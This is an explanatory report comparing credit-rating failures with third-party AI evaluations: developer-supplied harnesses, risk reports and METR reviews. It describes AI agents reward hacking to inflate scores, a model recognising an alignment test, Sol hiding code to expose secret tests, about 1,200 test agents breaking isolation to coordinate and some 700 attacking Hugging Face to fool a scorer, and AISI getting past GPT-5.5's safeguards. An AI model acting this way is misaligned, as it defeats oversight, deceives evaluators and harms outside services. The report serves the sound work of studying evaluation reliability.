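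The evidence about the agency's default standard is firmer. The agency had published the value of $D$ that it required for AAA, yet 91.2% of the AAA notes issued before April 2007 met only its standard for AA. The published value was the agency's own, and no arranger's model was involved. The lower standard added about 2.7 points to the AAA share. Around 1 April 2007 new deals began to comply with the published value, but the agency kept monitoring older deals under the lenient one. Another 27 CDOs had identical SDRs at each of 19 rating levels although their pools differed considerably, and it is hard to see how a model could have produced that.

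Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found that the department issuing new ratings at one agency used more favourable assumptions than the department monitoring existing deals. The deals that benefited most from this were more likely to be downgraded later. Competition may have encouraged this leniency, since Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that agencies adjusted their results upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

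The SEC's examiners also found that agencies had often made "out of model" adjustments, according to the Risk.net article *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*. In one email, an analyst worried that the firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, then added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". One email is weak evidence about the industry, since the examiners had gone through more than two million.

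Considerations outside the models seem to have mattered later too. Between March and August 2020, during the COVID crisis, S&P and Moody's downgraded about a quarter of the assets feeding into CLOs. In *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?*, Griffin and Nickerson (2020) found that only 2% of the CLO tranches by value were downgraded, and found support for non-model considerations as one explanation of the gap.

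Griffin and Tang estimate that, without the adjustments and under the published standard, the average AAA tranche had only enough support for a BBB rating. In the 2009 version, they estimate the resulting overvaluation at $86 billion across the 916 deals. Both estimates would shrink if the agency's SDR did not already allow for recoveries. The lenient default standard alone accounts for about $10 billion.

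### Should the models have been secret?

Keeping rating models secret would have made it harder for arrangers to design pools around them, but it probably wouldn't have hidden the models completely. Arrangers brought the agencies hundreds of similar deals and could have learned a good deal about a hidden model by watching which structures passed.

The argument for openness is that investors cannot check criteria they do not know. The Committee on the Global Financial System recommended giving users easier access to the models and letting them change key assumptions to see how a rating responded. It also wanted agencies to report how sensitive each tranche was to errors in default rates, recoveries and correlations, and regularly disclose their economic assumptions. An investor who had seen the required SDR rise from 43% to 63% after a small change in correlation might have questioned the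 AAA rating.

Openness also let outsiders catch the agency breaking its own rule. Because the agency had published both its AAA and AA standards, Griffin and Tang could show that most AAA notes met only the AA standard. The data alone would not have been enough to show this.

None of these studies compares a market with open models to one with secret models, so they cannot show which would have produced better ratings overall. They do suggest that secrecy would have addressed only part of the problem. Hiding CDO Evaluator might have made pools harder to tune, but an agency could still have applied a weaker standard than the one it advertised, and this would have been harder to discover. Before the crisis, arrangers could run the models, but the agencies largely did not disclose when they departed from them. Investors could get some of the same software, but they could not use it to find out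 when a committee had set its results aside.

After the crisis, S&P and Moody's proposed giving qualitative judgement more weight in their ratings. Griffin and Tang thought this was a step in the wrong direction. They wanted the agencies to publish more about their inputs, outputs and modelling so that outsiders could debate them.

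## How does a developer's test harness change what an evaluator finds?

AI developers often supply the test harness that evaluators use. This matters because the harness controls what a model can see and do during a test, and what resources it can use. On ordinary programming tasks, swapping one well-built harness for another seems to make little difference. The effects are large when a task is long or when the harness lacks something the task needs.

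### What a harness does during a test

A model's context window limits how much text it can read at once, and a long task soon produces more than that. Some harnesses stop the run when the window is full. Others use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the record with a shorter version that keeps the information still needed for the task. Without compaction, a model that has spent an hour mapping a computer network may run out of room before it can use the map.

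The choice of tools can change what a test measures. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) asked coding agents to fix real bugs from public software projects. The agents had web access in early runs, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, they downloaded the published fix. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

Retries matter most on long tasks. Suppose a task has 32 steps, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance of finishing without a mistake is $0.95^{32}$, or about 19%. If the harness lets the model notice a failed step and try it once more, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the chance of finishing rises to $0.9975^{32}$, or about 92%. On a single-step question the same retry would only raise the score from 95% to 99.75%. (Real failures are less independent than this, since a model that misunderstands a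 step will probably misunderstand it again.)

Results also depend on when a run ends and what counts as success. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, stopped each run after 20 minutes and then graded whatever code the agent had written. Of the 81 runs that hit the limit, 22 had already produced a correct solution. The original plan was to count every timeout as a failure, which would have missed those 22. In a February 2026 test by METR (2026), the scoring code at first rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks. METR found the fault by reading transcripts of tasks where one harness did surprisingly badly.

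### Long tasks and large budgets

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) compares harnesses with and without compaction on the company's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction as the record grew, so an evaluator who didn't use compaction would have underestimated the model. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and the result supports its view that evaluators should use a harness like its own. But the effect is plausible, and Liu and Han cite an outside study in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when its context window was very short.

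The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator. At 10 million tokens, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps, which a 59% improvement would raise to about 15.6. GPT-4o completed only 1.7 steps at the same budget, so newer models made a bigger difference than larger budgets did. Performance was still rising at the largest budget AISI tried, so even those results were lower bounds on what the models could do.

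AISI sometimes accepts a low estimate on purpose. When it measures time horizons, it uses a simple harness and caps each run at 2.5 million tokens, which it acknowledges understates what models can do. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. With it, AISI can compare one model with the next. This approach is sensible for tracking progress, but someone assessing whether a model is dangerous should not treat the capped figure as a limit on its abilities.

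Cheating, by contrast, can inflate scores. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, or getting a high score through a shortcut the test's designers did not intend. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness, and it believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators using different prompts could therefore disagree about a model's time horizon even if they treated cheating the same way.

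These corrections are large partly because the test was running out of hard tasks. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours from that set of tasks are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

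### Does the developer's own harness get better results?

In most direct comparisons on coding tasks, models have performed little or no better on average with their developer's harness than with other harnesses, even though developers build harnesses around their own models.

| Model | Success in the developer's harness | Success in an outside harness | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% (Codex) | 54.4% (deepagents) | Arjmandi |
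| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% (Claude Agent SDK) | 50.0% (deepagents) | Arjmandi |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% (Claude Code) | 93.1% (mini-SWE-agent), 93.4% (OpenCode) | Liu and Han |

Arjmandi ran each of 80 private tasks twice, which was enough to detect an average difference of about 12 points but not a small one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9 points lower with Anthropic's harness than with the neutral one on 61 tasks from real software projects, but almost 24 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems, and these differences offset each other in its average. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so somebody should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result.

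Liu and Han used more tasks and, as a control, reran the same model in the same harness. On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software repairs, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning without any change. Claude Code's lead of about 2 points with Opus 5.5 seems to be real on the larger set of tasks, but it disappeared on the 45 hardest.

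They did find exceptions. OpenCode, an open-source harness, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit a length limit. But OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks with a DeepSeek model. An evaluator therefore can't pick the best harness once and use it for every model.

METR's February test used longer tasks and reached a similar conclusion. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple ReAct harness in 50.7% of random resamplings of the data. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's other harness, Triframe, in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. One reason the developers' harnesses did not do better may be that they are built for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. METR also thought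 that a version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex might have done better, though probably not by more than a factor of two.

Liu and Han cite a study that found much bigger gaps. Scores from five harnesses on one model differed by 27.4 points, and one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. The second gap is mostly due to installation. Evaluators therefore have good reason to want the developer's setup instructions, because an outsider with a few days could easily end up with the 19.1% version and not know it.

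Harnesses can also affect results through their token use. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses and found that success rates differed by at most 8 points, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A wasteful harness looks fine when the token budget is generous, but under a fixed cap it may run out before the model finishes. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that computing resources alone can also move scores by more than the few points that often separate the top models on a leaderboard.

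### Whose harness should the evaluator use?

When testing for a dangerous capability, underestimating the model is usually worse than overestimating it. An evaluator that refuses the developer's harness to protect its independence may underestimate the model. The developer knows how it trained the model, and a harness that doesn't match that training can lower the model's scores. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, note that a model trained with one prompt format can fail dramatically when a test uses another. Liu and Han cite a finding that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in a different one.

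OpenAI has acted on this argument by giving evaluators specific guidance on how to get the strongest performance from its models. It asks those testing capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, which it calls a "common floor". OpenAI reasons that people will use the models through Codex, so a test in a more basic setup could miss some of what the models can do. Its playbook calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure.

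By giving this guidance, OpenAI helps design the test of its own model. An evaluator that follows the guidance learns how OpenAI believes one should get the most from the model, but not whether OpenAI knows of a better method and left it out. METR faced a version of this problem with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where its conclusions relied partly on OpenAI's assertions, including some about elicitation.

Taken literally, though, a floor does little harm to a capability test. If an evaluator also runs its own harness and uses the higher result, a weak supplied harness cannot lower the estimate. The supplied harness does harm if it displaces the evaluator's own work. Installing Codex, learning its quirks and reading through its failures all take time, and evaluators sometimes have only days. In a normal time-horizon evaluation, METR first tries harnesses on a small set of practice tasks, with Codex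 and Claude Code among the candidates, and then runs the chosen one on a separate, larger set. This seems better than a required floor, because the evaluator uses the developer's tool only when it works better, but METR says the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

OpenAI's incentives are also mixed. It sells coding ability, so it wants Codex to code well, and many of the skills that make a model useful to a programmer also make it useful to a hacker. A harness built to win customers is probably an honest attempt to get strong performance on software tasks. There is less reason to trust it in fields such as laboratory biology, where no comparable product depends on it. But on any safety test, the company would still prefer a result below the threshold that triggers costly precautions.

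The table sets out which result would suit the developer for each kind of claim, and what is known so far about actual bias.

| Claim under test | Result that suits the developer | How supplied material could mislead | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | A low score | The harness lacks memory, tools or budget that a capable attacker would have | Such gaps can lower scores. No known case of a developer supplying a deliberately weak harness |
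| The safeguards are strong | Few successful attacks | The supplied requests or setup are easier to defend against than real attacks | AISI got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on requests that OpenAI had supplied |
| The model beats its rivals | A high score relative to theirs | The harness suits the developer's model, or the developer reports its best run | Meta tested many private versions on a public leaderboard. No demonstrated Codex advantage over rival models |
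| The model seldom misbehaves | Few incidents | The test covers behaviour that the developer has already trained away | Possible, but not demonstrated |

A harness that brings out more from its developer's models is a cautious choice for testing whether those models are dangerous, but it biases comparisons with other companies' models. OpenAI suggests that Codex, which is open source, could also serve as the shared harness when evaluators compare coding agents from different companies. That would be unfair to Anthropic's or Google's models if Codex brings out more from OpenAI's. METR's results give no sign of an advantage for GPT-5, but they don't cover later models that OpenAI may have trained more heavily in Codex.

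In a comparison, taking the higher of two results is also a mistake, because scores vary by chance. Liu and Han cite work in which repeated runs of one unchanged coding setup had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. If a developer ran that setup ten times and published the best result, the published score would be about 2.3 points too high on average, which is often enough to decide who leads a leaderboard.

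### Test questions and audit tools

Developers also supply some of the test items, which are better at revealing weaknesses than at ruling them out. AISI's safeguard test of GPT-5.5 used a set of malicious cyber requests from OpenAI. AISI's experts built a custom harness with Codex to strengthen their attack, and they found one that worked across the supplied requests. OpenAI's choice of requests evidently did not protect it from a bad result. If AISI had failed to find such an attack, the result would have been harder to interpret, because outsiders would want to know whether other requests would have got through.

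Anthropic has published two tools for studying misbehaviour in AI models. Petri, released in October 2025, has one model play the user and simulate the tools in a made-up situation while the model under test responds. Another model then grades the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Bloom, released in December 2025, takes a description of one behaviour and writes many scenarios to measure how often that behaviour occurs. These tools let a small team test far more situations than it could write by hand.

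Petri's first published results covered 14 models, and Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the lowest-risk, slightly ahead of GPT-5. This isn't evidence of bias, since the model may simply have behaved well. One reasonable worry, though, is that a Claude model acting as judge might be more lenient towards writing like its own. Another is that Anthropic can use the same kind of audit while developing its models, which could improve them more on Petri's scenarios than elsewhere. Something similar happened when arrangers could run CDO Evaluator before asking for a rating.

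Both tools are open source, so an evaluator can read the grading instructions, write new scenarios and use a judge from another company. If the ranking of models stays the same after these changes, possible bias in the judge toward its own developer's models is much less of a concern. An evaluator that runs the default version on a new Claude model has mostly repeated Anthropic's own test.

A model's good behaviour in a test can also be weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI's playbook describes an Apollo Research test of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might lead its developer to remove the ability or block its release. The model answered nearly everything correctly, but its written reasoning showed signs in 52% of the samples that it had recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control runs. Apollo could report this because OpenAI had shared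 the reasoning. If the harness had returned only the answers, Apollo would have seen the same reassuring score without the signs that the model had recognised the test.

### Benchmarks that developers fund or rehearse

An independent organisation that runs a benchmark may still depend on a developer for money. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above any earlier model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying.

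Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and no evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on them. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the gap does not show that OpenAI misused its access. Epoch plainly erred by disclosing the funding late, which left readers of the first results unable to take it into account.

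The evidence of a distorted process is stronger for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. A developer that does this could publish only the version with the best score.

Choosing the best of 27 versions raises a score partly because one version may really be better, which is ordinary product development, and partly because some versions get lucky with their voters. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the top one would appear about 20 points better than it was. New votes after release would gradually remove this excess. The leaderboard's operators disputed how much the practice mattered, and the size of the effect depends on how many votes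 each version received. There is much less doubt that some developers had many more private attempts than others.

The public often can't tell how a developer got its score. In September 2026, published coding benchmarks put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) argues that such results come with too little information about harnesses, prompts and tools to support the comparison. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 reported results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, with developers' own reports the worst.

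When more than one organisation had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Such comparisons are rare, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one organisation. For those pairs, nobody has published a run in a second harness that might show how much the first one affected the score.

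## What goes wrong when evaluators work from documents the developer wrote?

An evaluator that reviews a developer's documents instead of testing the model depends largely on what the developer chooses to tell it. The best-documented errors come from METR's reviews, because METR has published several with detailed notes on how it worked. Other evaluators may well have had the same problems without describing them.

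### A survey of sixteen people

The clearest case is the section on automated research in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). An AI that could do AI research by itself might speed up progress enough to bring many other dangers sooner. Anthropic considered the risk of a catastrophe from this very low because it believed that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not close to fully automating AI research.

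Anthropic's tests no longer gave much support to the belief that Opus 4.6 fell short of an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal suite of research problems. On another suite it scored 0.613, just above Anthropic's 0.6 limit for ruling out a match with an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

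Five of the 16 survey respondents initially gave an answer other than the lowest-risk one. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, the document it publishes with a release, but left it out of the Risk Report's account of the survey. It had followed up with the five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or, on reflection, rated the model lower.

METR learned the rest by asking Anthropic, which shared the survey questions and some details of the follow-up and answered further questions in writing. Anthropic mentioned there that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* suggested saying, more accurately, that after follow-up fifteen participants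 put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

One answer was missing, and the other fifteen were weak evidence that the risk was very low, because the lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 staff had thought there was a 40% chance, they would have ticked the same box as 16 people who thought the chance was 1%, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

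The follow-up was itself biased. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could reduce the number of worrying answers but not increase it, even though some of the eleven others may also have misread the question. METR also thought staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct message than on a form. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, and rated the issue minor, but it had seen only Anthropic's summaries of the conversations.

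The form itself may have biased people in the same direction. Its title included ASL-4, a higher tier in Anthropic's system of safety levels, and staff read in the first line that their answers would help rule that tier in or out. The crucial question was in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Neutral wording would have helped, but METR doubts that people can judge these things well even then, based on its own randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity. Anthropic's staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread presumably reflects their different jobs, but such a wide range also suggests that the estimates are imprecise.

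METR's other main objection, which would apply even if the survey had been perfect, was that Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4.6 could not replace its researchers completely. Progress could still become dangerously fast if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research.

### Why METR agreed with the conclusion anyway

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the Risk Report.

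The evidence from months of public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR had relied on the same kind of evidence in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who received the same documents before the release would have had much less evidence, as would a reviewer of a model that the developer uses only internally, where outsiders have no chance to notice problems.

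METR graded its agreement with each claim separately from the quality of the argument. It agreed with the central claim, that risk is very low, but found significant issues with the reasoning behind it. Separate grades are more useful than a single grade like AAA, which didn't show investors whether the agency trusted the loan data. But they only help people who read past the headline. Someone who saw only the summary "METR agrees that risk is very low" would have a much better opinion of Anthropic's evidence than METR had, even though the summary is true.

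### Two versions and a veto

METR gave Anthropic two versions of this review on April 27, 2026. The original covered the Risk Report as it stood. The updated version covered the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it, so it dropped two complaints. One was about the miscounted answer. The other, a minor one, was that Anthropic had asked staff about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding but omitted that word when it reported their answers, which made the result sound stronger than it was.

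METR's original review reported a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence, but the summary of the updated review reports none. Someone who found only the updated version would have to read a footnote or the appendix to learn about the missing answer. METR kept the mistake visible by publishing both versions, and it tells readers to prefer the original.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers only the last draft of Anthropic's report. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with the report, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. Anthropic had fixed many of the earlier issues, which is a good reason to hold a review. But readers cannot see most of the issues it fixed, so they cannot judge how reliable its documents are before outside review.

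Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information from the 2026 review and, because the process was still a pilot, a general right to veto publication. It made no redactions, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants to move towards terms that allow redactions but no veto.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In October their review was still subject to a veto, though they expected future work to have different terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, mentions only a right to redact non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right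 and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information.

### What a review of methods can establish

An evaluator can also review how a developer runs an experiment. METR did this in 2025, when OpenAI tried to make its gpt-oss models as dangerous as a malicious user could. OpenAI chose a review because few outsiders could repeat the training involved. That is a fair reason for not asking them to repeat it, but it doesn't clearly explain why outsiders could not have tested the resulting model.

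OpenAI limited METR's recommendations to additional tests and ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities. They had to bear on catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days. METR read a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on a different model, o4-mini. It did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

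OpenAI reported that it had incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations. At least one of the nine dealt with a test that could have decided the outcome. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, was close to the level of danger the company calls "High" and had beaten the expert baseline on all but one of four biology tests, ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory protocols. METR asked OpenAI to check this test more carefully. An earlier version turned out to overestimate performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI also added protocols with deliberate errors to the training data, which should have made the simulated attack stronger.

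A review like this can establish that an experiment was well designed and can improve the design while there is still time. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth partly addressed. The recommendations varied in importance, so the count of nine out of 17 is a poor measure of how much the review improved the design.

METR also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first answered that it used a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous, but not whether the result fell below OpenAI's thresholds. In credit ratings, by contrast, Griffin and Tang could show that an agency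 had broken its AAA standard because the agency had published the standard.

Evaluators also cannot confirm from a methods review that the developer carried out the experiment as described. METR judged the changes by reading OpenAI's finished paper and its explanations.

A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. METR changed none of its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a passage that discussed the criteria for High by comparing the published paper with an earlier draft that OpenAI considered confidential. This left readers with less evidence about those criteria, the point on which METR was least satisfied.

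### Statements that METR could not check

Anthropic produced nearly all the material METR received for the 2025 pilot review. It shared an unredacted draft of its report, an internal critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy for Claude Opus 4. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research about an early version of the model.

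To identify what it was taking on trust, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. These included that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant capability, and that Anthropic was not withholding anything else essential to judging how dangerous the model could be. The answers are not public. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, which might have exposed a misleading one. Anthropic invited volunteers and allowed private interviews, but METR had completed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, which is mildly reassuring.

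METR could not verify some figures at all. Anthropic argued in part that Opus 4 resembled earlier models that had proved fairly safe. To support this, it gave METR estimates of the growth in effective compute, meaning the computation a model would have needed if training methods had stayed the same. METR received some explanation of the method but could not directly check the estimates.

One of Anthropic's checklist answers was probably wrong. Developers and evaluators read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and this works less well if training has penalised the model for writing such things down. Anthropic first told METR that the training pressure on the reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Only Anthropic could check this,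 so a developer that wanted to mislead METR could have repeated its first answer.

### Four kinds of error

These cases contain four kinds of error. An evaluator needs different information to find each of them.

| Error | Example | What an evaluator needs in order to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The Risk Report left out the five staff who first gave other answers | Another document on the same subject, here the system card |
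| Favourable wording | "None of the participants believed" included someone who had not directly answered | The individual answers |
| Selective follow-up | Anthropic went back only to staff whose answers implied more risk | A list of who was contacted, and ideally the messages |
| Unverifiable attestation | Anthropic described the training pressure as negligible | The underlying training records, or a developer willing to look again |

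Small errors can add up when they all favour the developer. In the survey, five of the 16 people started outside the lowest-risk group. Four moved into it after the follow-up, Anthropic counted the fifth there as well, and readers of the Risk Report saw a unanimous result. Each step has an innocent explanation, which is that a developer that believes its model is safe will naturally look harder at answers that seem wrong to it.

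Many errors in loan tapes were easier to define than the problem with the survey. A tape that left out a borrower's second mortgage was false, and a credit bureau's records could show that. The survey is more like the accurate but misleading tapes that Rajan and his colleagues studied. An evaluator could have confirmed that 16 people took part and that the median productivity gain was 100%, and still have been misled.

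### Why evaluators read private documents anyway

An evaluator that only tested the model and refused to read private documents would have missed most of these errors. Testing through an API cannot show what a company's staff think of a model or how the company trained it. Buck, a member of Redwood Research writing on the forum LessWrong, expects companies to supply most of the facts that matter for risk, even in the most dangerous period, and outsiders to generate only a small part. If he is right, someone outside the company has to be good at reading what it supplies.

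Private documents can also expose favourable wording in public ones. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version METR saw was less definite, a difference that no test of the model would have revealed. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

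Evaluators now rely on material from the developer even when they can test the model themselves. For its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran a few tests, but it relied primarily on information from Anthropic and its own knowledge of earlier models. The information from Anthropic included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

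According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of the relevant information would help malicious users or competitors, so the company shows it to evaluators and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. This works best when the private fact is simple. For example, readers can reasonably take METR's word that a survey respondent did not answer a question.

A judgement is harder to accept when experts could interpret the evidence in several ways. Cotra (2026), who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that it cannot develop safety standards while it depends on opaque judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) soon provided an example. Anthropic let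 METR state its main conclusions about risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot test other interpretations themselves.

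## Can an evaluator rely on summaries written by the developer's own model?

An evaluator who gets a developer's raw records may have far more text than people can read, so a model has to read most of it. The fullest public account of this comes from the August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which Wijk and colleagues relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's summaries helped them find evidence of what the agents had done, but were much weaker support for any claim that something had not happened.

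### How three people read 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

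The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) compares the transcripts to 10,000 typical novels. If a novel takes eight hours to read, three people reading ten hours a day would need more than seven years. Wijk and colleagues had six days, and they call a similar investigation in that time without AI "completely infeasible", which seems right. The realistic alternatives were a much longer investigation or a close reading of a small sample.

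The evaluators worked mostly through what they call sweeps. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, investigated some transcripts further, and wrote an overall analysis. So Sol had usually selected the evidence twice before a person saw any of it.

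The team ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, and its agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators did not have time to read and use much of the output from three of the sweeps. They read many messages and excerpts from many transcripts themselves, but Sol had usually chosen the excerpts.

The free credit came to about $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off safeguards that had stopped Sol from handling material about hacking.

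### What could be wrong with the summaries

Wijk and colleagues caught some of Sol's errors, though not always quickly, and expect that they missed others. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Spot checks were difficult because short excerpts made little sense without their context and Sol's reports were hard to follow. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

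Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Each analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, so the agents also had trouble seeing the whole incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes the unreleased model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt found that the agents under investigation were not easy to understand, even with analysts about as capable as those agents.

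Sol also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and labelled the change as routine diagnostics. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, and it replied that the first account may have overstated the concern, because the attacker had approval from "the board". The board was the group of agents on the message board, many of which were carrying out the attack. The reviewer added that the attacker might also have had the repository owner's approval.

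The review softened an account that was already mild. A fresh copy of a model may catch another copy's careless mistakes, but it is less reliable at catching a bias they share.

The method also gave no protection against deliberate deception. Sol had taken part in the attack it was describing, and in June METR had caught it hiding code in trial submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Wijk and colleagues did not notice Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have. They also worried that reading about agents helping one another might make Sol more inclined to do the same. Greenblatt says they had no strong reason to expect sabotage. On this evidence, honest mistakes and overly charitable interpretations are more likely problems than deception, though a deceptive analyst could do more damage.

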